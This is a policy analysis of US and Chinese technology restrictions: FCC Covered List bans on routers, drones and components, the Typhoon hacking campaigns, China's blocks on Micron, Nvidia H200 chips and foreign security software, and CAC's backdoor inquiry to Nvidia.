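Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecom and video equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the use is unrelated to government work. It does not stop a shop from importing a Hikvision camera and selling it to a household. According to the National Law Review, the FCC bars network operators from using federal subsidies to buy listed equipment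 and runs a "rip and replace" programme to help small operators remove it.

The Commerce Department has potentially the broadest power. Under Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, it may prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. This power covers software, which needs no radio authorisation, and can be used to end support for products that people already own. In June 2024 Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and, starting that September, from updating existing customers' copies. The FCC added the software to the Covered List in July. Under the FCC rule reproduced by PocketLaw, such a Commerce determination is itself grounds for a listing.

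### From named companies to whole product classes

The FCC listed the five companies in March 2021 but continued to authorise their equipment. Congress told it to stop in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021. The FCC adopted the resulting ban in November 2022, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, and the ban took effect in February 2023. The FCC then widened it repeatedly.

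| FCC decision | What it newly barred | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | New telecom and video-surveillance models from the five companies | Models approved earlier |
| October 2025 | Other makers' products containing a listed company's radio module | Products containing its other parts |
| December 2025 | New foreign-made drones and critical drone components | Most approved models, and exempted products |
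| March 2026 | New foreign-made consumer routers | Approved models, and routers already in use |
| June 2026 | Older models from the five companies for security-related uses | Use of equipment that Americans already own |
| July 2026 | Certain products containing a listed company's logic-bearing components, from 13 October | The same kinds of parts from unlisted companies |
| July 2026 | New foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots | Approved models, and exempted products |

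The 2022 ban did not stop other manufacturers from building a listed company's parts into their own products, and the component rules address this gap. The October 2025 order applied only to modular transmitters, which are self-contained radio units that a manufacturer can fit into a larger device. In July 2026 the FCC extended the restriction to logic-bearing hardware, broadly chips and similar parts that process data. It applies if the part's maker could not itself have got the finished device authorised.

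On 22 October the FCC used the new rule to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, both containing chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Manufacturers may struggle to comply because nobody publishes a complete list of the subsidiaries whose components trigger the ban. The Legal 500 notes that Huawei's own 2023 filing of affiliates did not mention HiSilicon. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the FCC is considering whether to require detailed parts lists and to extend the ban to all components from listed companies.

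The list defines its product classes by where a device is produced. "Production" covers any major stage of making the device, including design and development, so a router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam counts as foreign. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, foreign components alone do not make an American-produced router foreign.

The drone ban was aimed at DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones sold in America, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bans Import of New Foreign-Made Wi-Fi Routers* (2026), but it applied to every foreign maker. The power-inverter entry, which covers devices that feed current from solar panels or batteries into the grid, was at first just as broad. In August the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work in parallel with a utility's grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication. The narrower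 entry is much easier to justify, because an attacker who could switch off thousands of these inverters together might destabilise the grid, while off-grid inverters pose no such danger.

The same revision removed inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing, on the grounds that Congress and the president already regarded them as domestic. The credit has some bearing on security because it excludes products made with material help from certain foreign entities, but eligibility for it is a poor test of whether someone can hack a device.

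The June 2026 decision again concerned the five companies. According to the broadcaster CNA, Americans could keep using equipment they had already bought, and the order did not affect older drones or routers. Hikvision said the move was "not based on technical evidence or findings" (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

Later rules can still affect approved products. Broadband Breakfast reports that in January 2026 the FCC revoked authorisations it had granted to the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel shortly before the drone ban. The FCC has also proposed to stop imports of some approved drones that it calls "military-grade", according to Pillsbury. A manufacturer must normally keep an approved product identical to the version the FCC authorised, which creates problems for companies already using it. Intel, for example, needed a waiver in October to change the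 hardware of automated vehicles in its factories.

The FCC is also restricting who may test products for the American market. From December 2028 it will recognise laboratories only in the United States and in places that have a reciprocal agreement, so laboratories in mainland China will be excluded. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3% of current testing takes place in China. The restriction could affect far more products than the Covered List does, since Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026) explains that it applies whether or not a product falls into a listed category.

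### What companies must reveal to get an exemption

A company that wants to sell a new foreign-made router can apply for a conditional approval, which lasts up to 18 months. The Department of Homeland Security or the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) decides whether to grant it. One approval can cover several models from the same company, according to the Wiley alert *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer Grade Routers Added to Covered List*.

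The applicant must disclose its full ownership structure, everyone who owns at least 5%, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any foreign government influence. It must supply a bill of materials listing the origin of every component, and state where the design, software and firmware come from and who is responsible for updates. It must explain why it doesn't make the router in the United States and submit a plan, with deadlines, for starting or expanding production there. The plan includes investment over the next one to five years, and the applicant must report progress every quarter.

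Under the application guidance, a company doesn't have to say how quickly it fixes security flaws, how long it will support the router, or whether anyone independent has tested the router's software. The two departments may request more information, so they could ask these questions privately. But a company with a poor security record and an attractive factory plan could easily complete the published application. Mondaq's commentary also questioned whether the government would carry out security audits, since attackers typically exploit flawed firmware and weak passwords.

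The FCC reported in November that 71 companies had received conditional approvals across all the product classes and that reviews now took 24 days on average. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) says that, by the FCC's account, these companies have together promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 American jobs. The promises average about $62 million and 66 jobs per company. The FCC presents the investment as a benefit of the list, and its chairman, Carr, says the exemptions have gone to "trusted producers".

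In practice, the exemptions may turn a ban on foreign products into something closer to a ban on Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Broadband Breakfast, hoped officials would exempt nearly every company from allied and partner countries but not Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the ban formally covers every country but is widely understood to target China. If China is the target, the government could have listed only Chinese-controlled manufacturers. Covering every country gave it bargaining power over where allied and American companies build their products.

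### Chinese carriers and their data centres

The Covered List also includes services from China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, China's three big state-owned carriers. The FCC has denied or revoked their authority to offer certain telecom services in the United States, but the House Select Committee on China found that all three still had a presence in American telecom networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026). TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* reports that China Telecom's American subsidiary listed eight points of presence, which are sites where a carrier's equipment exchanges traffic with other networks.

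On 30 April 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed to bar American carriers from interconnecting with listed companies unless those companies had obtained its permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) reports that the ban could extend to data centres and points of presence owned by listed entities. CNA describes the proposal as effectively stopping Chinese carriers from operating data centres in the United States, since a data centre that cannot exchange traffic with surrounding networks can offer customers little.

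China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries and that a blanket ban would fracture the global network. The company has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, but a large American telecom trade group also objected, according to Qi (2026) in *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times. TelecomTV reports that the FCC was also considering a ban on interconnecting with carriers that use listed companies' equipment, which would be a much larger step because operators in many countries rely on Huawei.

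The FCC was still considering the interconnection ban in late November 2026, according to *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. It had tightened the rules for international carriers, which may no longer add listed equipment but need not remove listed equipment they already have, according to Wiley's *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026). On 19 November, hours after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the FCC voted to cut the Chinese carriers' direct access to American phone numbers, saying it wanted to stop illegal automated calls. China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and said it had no factual basis, according to The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026).

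### The Typhoon operations

The agencies behind the router ban based their case largely on three hacking campaigns that Microsoft named Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon. The US government attributes all three to China. The agencies said that foreign-produced routers were "directly implicated", but the published determination does not identify the models.

The US government publicly warned about Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes it as an extensive penetration of American computer infrastructure, including utility and transport systems in the United States and Guam. The hackers took control of small-office routers and sent their traffic through them, so their connections seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. In January 2024 the Justice Department said it had removed the hackers' software from hundreds of routers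 under a court order. Most of these routers were made by the American companies Cisco and Netgear and were too old to receive security updates.

Flax Typhoon used a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that attackers control together. American agencies said in September 2024 that it contained more than 260,000 devices and that a Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, managed it. The devices included routers, cameras, video recorders and network storage from manufacturers in several countries. The agencies thought that manufacturers probably still supported many of the devices, so old age does not fully explain how they were hijacked.

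The Salt Typhoon hackers, whose campaign the government disclosed in October 2024, broke into major American telecom companies and gained access to sensitive communications. They targeted the large routers that carry traffic within and between networks. In a joint advisory in 2025, American and allied agencies listed known flaws in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and said they had not seen the hackers use previously unknown flaws. Cisco had published a fix for one of the listed flaws in 2018. The March 2026 listing covers only consumer-grade routers intended mainly for homes, so it would not have kept the targeted routers out of telecom networks had it been in force at the time.

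China denies responsibility, and its foreign ministry has dismissed the accusations as disinformation. In 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had blamed Beijing to win larger budgets. The American attribution is more convincing, because private security researchers also tracked the operations and allied governments examined some of the evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that American officials had taken a Chinese official's ambiguous remarks at a private meeting as an indirect admission about Volt Typhoon. Beijing has never publicly accepted that interpretation.

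The FCC counts routers from American brands as foreign-made if their hardware is built in Asia. By that definition, foreign-made routers played a part in these intrusions. It is much harder to show that the routers were vulnerable because they were made abroad.

### Does foreign production make routers less secure?

Most routers in American homes and businesses are made abroad, so most hacked routers would be too, even if foreign-made routers were no easier to hack. To show that origin matters, the government would need to compare how often hackers compromise foreign-made and American-made routers of similar age and type, but there are hardly any American-made routers to compare. Hively (2026), in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, reported in July that no entirely American consumer model existed.

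The determination also mentions backdoors, which are hidden functions that let someone other than the owner access, monitor or disable a device. The FCC's notice quotes the determination as warning of "a built-in backdoor", but the attached text refers to "potential built-in backdoors". In the incidents the agencies describe, outsiders exploited flaws or changed a router's settings after breaking in, and none involved a backdoor that the manufacturer had planted.

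A better argument concerns companies that have to obey Chinese law. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within 48 hours of discovering them, which could give state hackers time to use a flaw before it is fixed. Beijing could also order a company to send its customers a malicious update. These dangers depend much more on who writes the software, and which government can give them orders, than on where the factory is. They justify suspicion of some Chinese suppliers, but not of an American company that assembles routers in Vietnam or a German company that designs them in Germany.

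### TP-Link

It can be difficult to decide whether a supplier is Chinese. TP-Link, for example, began in Shenzhen, but TP-Link Systems, which sells the brand's routers in the United States, is headquartered in California. The company says it has separated from the Chinese business and makes its products for the US market in Vietnam. Critics say it still has engineers in China, whom Beijing could pressure.

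American lawmakers had targeted TP-Link over its Chinese links before the router ban, and the Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had proposed banning its products. The evidence of hacking is stronger for TP-Link routers than for most brands. In October 2024, Microsoft described a large network of hijacked routers, most of them made by TP-Link, that Chinese hackers used to try common passwords on many accounts. The determination cites this case without naming TP-Link. Microsoft's findings do not show that TP-Link helped the hackers.

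The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that TP-Link had about 65% of the American market for home and small-business routers, but TP-Link disputes this and has put its share at roughly a third. Neither figure is a good measure of how much of the market is "Chinese". A count by factory location would leave out the routers TP-Link makes in Vietnam and might include routers that American brands make in China. The March 2026 listing blocked TP-Link's new models without any finding about the company, so the government could avoid the question.

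### Would a ban on new models reduce the risk?

The ban did nothing at first about the routers that hackers were already using. Lerman Senter's *FCC Prohibits New Foreign Made Consumer Routers* notes that, unlike the programme for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, the ban doesn't require homes and businesses to stop using or replace their routers. Shops can also still import and sell models approved before March 2026.

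The ban could make security worse for a while, because if new models are scarce or expensive, people may keep old routers that manufacturers no longer update, which is the weakness that Volt Typhoon exploited. Manufacturers also generally may not change an approved router once its product class is on the Covered List, and this could have stopped them from fixing security flaws in routers they still update. The FCC issued a waiver for software and firmware updates that protect consumers. Mondaq's commentary gave its original expiry date as 1 March 2027, with a possible extension. If the FCC let such a waiver lapse, the ban would leave millions of routers with known flaws.

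The long-term case for the ban is stronger. If TP-Link and similar companies get no exemptions, their share of American homes should fall as people replace their routers, leaving fewer devices whose makers Beijing might be able to pressure. But the government could get most of that benefit without banning Netgear's new models, by excluding only companies with significant operations under Chinese control.

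Security standards would deal more directly with the flaws that hackers have used. The agencies took their definition of a router from *Recommended Cybersecurity Requirements for Consumer-Grade Router Products*, a 2024 document by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. However, their published guidance on exemptions does not require applicants to meet the document's recommendations.

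## China's refusals of American chips and security software

Unlike the FCC, Beijing did not publish most of the restrictions that hurt Nvidia. It conveyed them to customs agents or in meetings with buyers, and it has not publicly acknowledged them.

Chinese measures take four main forms:

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published review decision | CAC, with other ministries | Operators of critical information infrastructure | CAC changes its decision; the review rules set out no appeal |
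| Procurement list | The finance and industry ministries and a state testing centre | Government and Communist Party bodies | The centre approves more products, or the ministries change the standard |
| Customs instruction | The customs administration | Importers and the agents who clear their goods | A new instruction, or permission for a particular purchase |
| Unpublished advice | Any regulator with power over the company | Nobody formally, but companies rarely ignore it | Another meeting or phone call |

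Beijing can reverse the informal measures most easily because it never has to announce the change. A foreign supplier also has little chance of contesting them, because the instructions go to its customers and may not be in writing.

### The Micron decision of 2023

On 31 March 2023, CAC announced a review of the products that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, sold in China. On 21 May it said the products had failed the review because they had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems that endangered critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure would seriously harm the country. CAC told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying from Micron but did not describe any specific flaw.

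China's review rules don't require reviewers to find a security flaw in a product. Reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt a network, and also whether politics, diplomacy or trade might interrupt its supply. By 2023 Washington had cut off supplies to Huawei and restricted advanced chips for all of China, so reviewers could raise the supply objection against any American company.

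Exactly whom the decision binds is unclear, because Chinese regulators decide which companies operate critical infrastructure and notify them but publish no full list. Makers of phones and personal computers could apparently continue to buy Micron's memory. In June 2023 Micron estimated that the decision put at risk about half of its sales to customers headquartered in China, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

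Micron made much more sense as a target for retaliation than as the first target of a government worried mainly about spying. Memory chips have no network connection of their own, although drives built from them run firmware that an attacker could alter. Chinese buyers could switch fairly cheaply to similar products from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and the US government had put YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List five months earlier. CAC may still have found real security problems, but it published no findings that outsiders could check.

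### Replacing foreign computers in government offices

China's distrust of American computers has a better documented basis. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that it collected data from American internet companies on a huge scale. Later disclosures from the same documents described NSA break-ins at Huawei, and agency staff intercepting American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance tools.

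Soon afterwards, in May 2014, the central government's procurement centre excluded Microsoft's Windows 8 from an order for new computers. Reuters found in 2015 that the number of Cisco products on the centre's approved list had fallen from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered state offices to replace their foreign hardware and software within three years.

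The current system dates from December 2023, when the finance and industry ministries published standards under which government and Party bodies, down to the township level, must require "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems when they buy computers. A state testing centre published the first list of qualifying products, all from Chinese companies. Beijing thus shut Intel, AMD and Microsoft out of most new government computers without issuing a decision against any of them.

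The list excludes American companies more thoroughly than American technology. One approved supplier, Hygon, based its early processors on a design licensed from AMD. But Hygon is under Chinese jurisdiction, so the US government cannot give it orders.

These standards are the closest Chinese equivalent of Section 889. Beijing later extended the principle to data centres. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. Officials have not published this guidance, unlike the office standards.

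### Chips at the border

According to *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China* (Alleyne, 2025), Beijing's advice to avoid the H20 effectively closed Nvidia's last channel into the Chinese market. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs teams at major ports were enforcing the advice by inspecting chip shipments to make sure that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and another Nvidia product designed for China. The teams then widened their search to all advanced chips, including those smuggled into the country in breach of US export controls, so on this account they were helping to enforce those controls for a while.

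Trump's decision that December to allow sales of the H200 meant Beijing again had to choose whether to accept American chips. Officials from the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and how they would use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials were considering import limits that depended on how much a company spent on Chinese chips. One proposal would have required companies to buy a fixed ratio of domestic chips with each H200 purchase, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

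China blocked Nvidia's H200 chips in the same week that BIS formally opened the way for their export. Customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter China, and on 13 January 2026 officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. One source called the instruction "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

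About two weeks later, while Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Months later, in mid-May, Washington had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a chip. A source quoted in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that something on the American side had partly triggered the shift, but could not say exactly what.

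On 15 May, the final day of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Chinese customs added an Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, to its list of banned goods. Nvidia had cut the card's memory and bandwidth to comply with American export controls. The card was meant for gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers who couldn't get better chips had been buying it too, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Because officials can't summon everyone who buys a graphics card the way they can summon Tencent, a customs ban was the obvious way to keep the card out.

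### The advice on security software

In the same week as the January H200 block, Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli suppliers, according to three people quoted in *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Two of them named the American companies VMware, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet and the Israeli company Check Point. The third gave a longer list that included CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Mandiant and Wiz. Reuters could not find out how many companies had received the notice, and the regulators did not respond.

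The sources said that the authorities feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Much security software does work roughly this way. To catch an intruder, it needs access to files, programs and network traffic throughout a company, and many products send suspicious material to the supplier for analysis. The supplier can also change the software remotely, which can cause great damage even by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The US government used similar reasoning when it banned Kaspersky's products.

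The choice of companies is harder to explain on security grounds. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty all said they did not sell in China, so telling Chinese companies to drop their products would have achieved little. Fortinet, with three offices in mainland China, and Palo Alto Networks, with four there and one in Macau, had more to lose. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point had each published reports of alleged Chinese hacking in the preceding months. Beijing may have wanted to punish companies for such reports, or an official may have listed the best-known foreign names.

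### What officials have confirmed

American officials have spoken openly about China's block on H200 purchases. After the May summit, Trump told reporters that China "chose not to" approve them because "they want to develop their own", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said any movement was now up to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said a month earlier that Beijing wanted to steer investment to its own chipmakers. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China.

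These statements are good evidence that few chips had arrived, but weaker evidence of why. The officials were describing another government's motives, and they were defending their own decision to permit the sales, which looks less risky if China isn't buying.

China's customs administration, industry ministry and NDRC did not respond to Reuters about the January block, and the ministry and the NDRC also did not respond in May and November. The wording of the customs instruction and the accounts of who approved what therefore rest on unnamed sources. The evidence for the gaming card is a little better, because the Financial Times cited a document as well as two people.

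Unnamed sources also gave different figures for the American limit on H200s per customer, 75,000 in Reuters and 100,000 in the Financial Times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then published licence data for December 2025 to May 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The data show that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, a total that may include AMD's equivalent of the H200. In all, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,000. American licensing therefore limited what Chinese companies could order, but it can't explain why almost none of the approved chips had arrived by July.

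### Who received chips anyway

Beijing began to allow some H200 imports during the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies each received about 10,000 chips and that the NDRC still had to approve every purchase. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November. Officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference.

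Regulators directed companies to put most of the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but the city's data centres lack the capacity to run them all. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong by November would need about 750 megawatts. The city's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, most of it presumably in use already, and the large site meant to ease the shortage will not open until 2029.

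Researchers may have had a separate way to obtain H200s. In January officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. A university procurement result of 21 October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than twice the $27,000 that Chinese technology companies had expected to pay.

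The most awkward reports concern several H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an allegedly bought despite American controls. The university does military research and has been on the US Entity List for more than two decades. Asked about the reports in November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times, and complained that Washington was stretching the idea of national security.

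If the reports are right, they are embarrassing for both governments. The United States has tried for years to keep its technology away from this university. China publicly accused the NSA in 2022 of hacking it, which makes it a strange place to install an American chip that Beijing suspects of having hidden functions. But Beijing may not have approved the purchase. CNA's sources said that small quantities of H200s were reaching China through intermediaries, and a few cards in a laboratory cut off from the internet would be unlikely to leak anything.

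### Why refuse chips that Washington had tried to withhold?

Beijing objected for years to American limits on chip sales and then refused many of the chips. It may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers, bargaining with Washington, or worrying about hidden functions in the chips.

If Beijing's aim is to protect Chinese chipmakers, we would expect it to refuse foreign chips where Chinese companies can supply something similar and make exceptions where they can't. It has mostly done this. According to The Business Times, Huawei had products that rivalled the H20 by January but still lagged far behind the H200, and Beijing was much stricter about the H20. According to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, most Chinese AI companies still relied on Nvidia for training, though many had started to use domestic chips for inference. Beijing allowed exceptions for training. The proposals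 to tie H200 purchases to orders for Chinese chips make little sense unless officials wanted to help Chinese suppliers.

Those suppliers have a lot to gain. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to be worth $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86% of it, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*. But Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, Nvidia will get a large part of the market that protection was supposed to reserve for Huawei. However, the companies had also ordered two million H200s, most of which never reached them.

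The timing of China's decisions does not consistently fit a bargaining strategy, in which a government tightens restrictions before talks and loosens them in return for something. The January block at first seemed to fit. Trump was planning to visit Beijing in April, though he went in May, and Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group said Beijing was seeing what bigger concessions it could get on American technology controls, according to Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026). But Beijing approved 400,000 chips two weeks later without any concession that Washington announced. It banned the gaming card on the last day of the May summit, too late to use the threat there, and let in the first H200s in the summer, when the next summit was still weeks away.

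The September summit in Washington is the strongest evidence against the view that China refuses American chips to gain bargaining leverage. Export controls hardly seem to have come up, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), and neither government mentioned them in its initial account of the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. Chan thought Beijing had become more confident in its own chip supply. Refusing H200s also puts little pressure on a government in which many people never wanted to sell them. Rare earths give China much more leverage, and when it used that leverage in 2025, Washington gave up its controls on chip-design software.

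Fear of hidden functions should produce a different pattern, with the strictest rules for ministries, armed forces and critical infrastructure, and more concern about what a chip can access than about how fast it is. The Micron decision and the office standards roughly fit this pattern. The software advice does too, since few products have more access to a company's secrets than security software. The American rule that sends every H200 through a US laboratory before it goes to China could also raise this fear, given the NSA's past interceptions of network equipment.

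The exceptions for H200s are hard to reconcile with a serious fear of spying. ByteDance and Tencent hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese people, and Beijing let them have the chips for their most valuable research. Sending the rest to Hong Kong wouldn't prevent spying, because a compromised chip could leak Tencent's data from a Hong Kong data centre as easily as from one in Shenzhen.

Fear of being cut off is a better explanation. If someone disables the chips a company uses to train a model, or Washington blocks sales of replacements, the company loses time, but if this happens to the chips that run the finished model, its customers lose the service. A government worried about this would allow American chips for training but require Chinese ones for inference, which is what officials reportedly told companies in July. Beijing has good reason to worry, since Washington restricted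 the H20 even though Nvidia had built it to comply with US rules.

The motives for the chip restrictions are hard to separate, because buying from Huawei both protects Huawei and reduces dependence on the United States. Together, these two aims explain the H200 decisions fairly well. Bargaining might explain the timing of one or two of those decisions. Fear of secret surveillance is a much more convincing explanation for the restrictions on security software and government computers than for those on the H200.

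### After the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on rented computing. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This prospect gives Chinese companies a reason to wait and Beijing another reason to have domestic alternatives ready by then.

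The summit produced no announced change to China's import restrictions. In Washington, Huang's resignation over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy had increased pressure for tougher controls. The two governments have extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

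It is also unclear whether Beijing will carry out its threat of countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, NDTV reported. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls because doing so would wreck the truce. A change of policy on the H200 would probably appear first in Hong Kong. The chips there have already left the United States, so Beijing could let approved buyers bring them into the mainland without waiting for Nvidia to resume shipments.

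## Demands to see chip design documents

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, asked Nvidia to show that its H20 chip had no backdoor. No public source shows that the regulator wanted the chip's complete design. Governments on both sides ask chipmakers for many kinds of information, most of which would not help anyone copy a chip.

Design documents are the files and papers that describe a chip. Engineers first write the chip's logic in a language that looks like computer code. Design software then builds the layout file from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. The engineers also write firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip.

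| What a government requests | What it reveals | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A written explanation | The maker's own account of the chip | Very little |
| Test results | How the chip behaved under the conditions tested | Compare the chip with its own |
| Firmware source code | How the chip starts up, manages itself and checks updates | Copy features, or look for flaws to attack |
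| The logic description | How the chip does its computing | Adapt the design for another factory |
| The layout file | The position of every transistor and wire | Copy the chip with a matching factory process, or work back to its logic |
| Customers and transistor count | Who is buying, and roughly how big the chip is | Compete for those customers, but not copy the chip |

A government looking for a backdoor would learn most from the logic description and the firmware, which chipmakers have strong reasons to keep secret. Without access to TSMC's factories, Huawei couldn't build an H100 from Nvidia's logic description, but its engineers could reuse parts of the design. The layout would be harder to reuse because it follows the rules of one TSMC manufacturing process.

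Test results are much safer to share, but they can't rule out a backdoor. A designer could add a hidden function that activates only when the chip receives a particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> such numbers, so a laboratory trying a billion a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one.

### What CAC asked Nvidia

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), it asked the company to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and "submit relevant supporting documentation". *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the documents "relevant proof materials". AFP's *Nvidia says no 'backdoors' in chips as China questions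 security* (2025) translates the risks as "vulnerabilities and backdoors", which would also cover accidental flaws.

On the public evidence, CAC asked for an explanation and unspecified supporting documents. None of these versions mentions source code, logic or layouts, though "proof materials" is vague enough to include them, and officials may have been more specific in the meeting.

CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cybersecurity Law is the most relevant to a backdoor because it forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs and requires them to fix and report flaws. As grounds for concern, CAC said that "serious security issues" had come to light and that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia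 over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). CAC didn't name the experts. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips.

A summons of this kind is less formal than CAC's 2023 cybersecurity review of Micron, and it doesn't have to end in a published decision. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The next day, a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on the company to provide convincing security proofs. CAC has announced no finding since, and neither it nor Nvidia has said publicly what documents, if any, the company provided.

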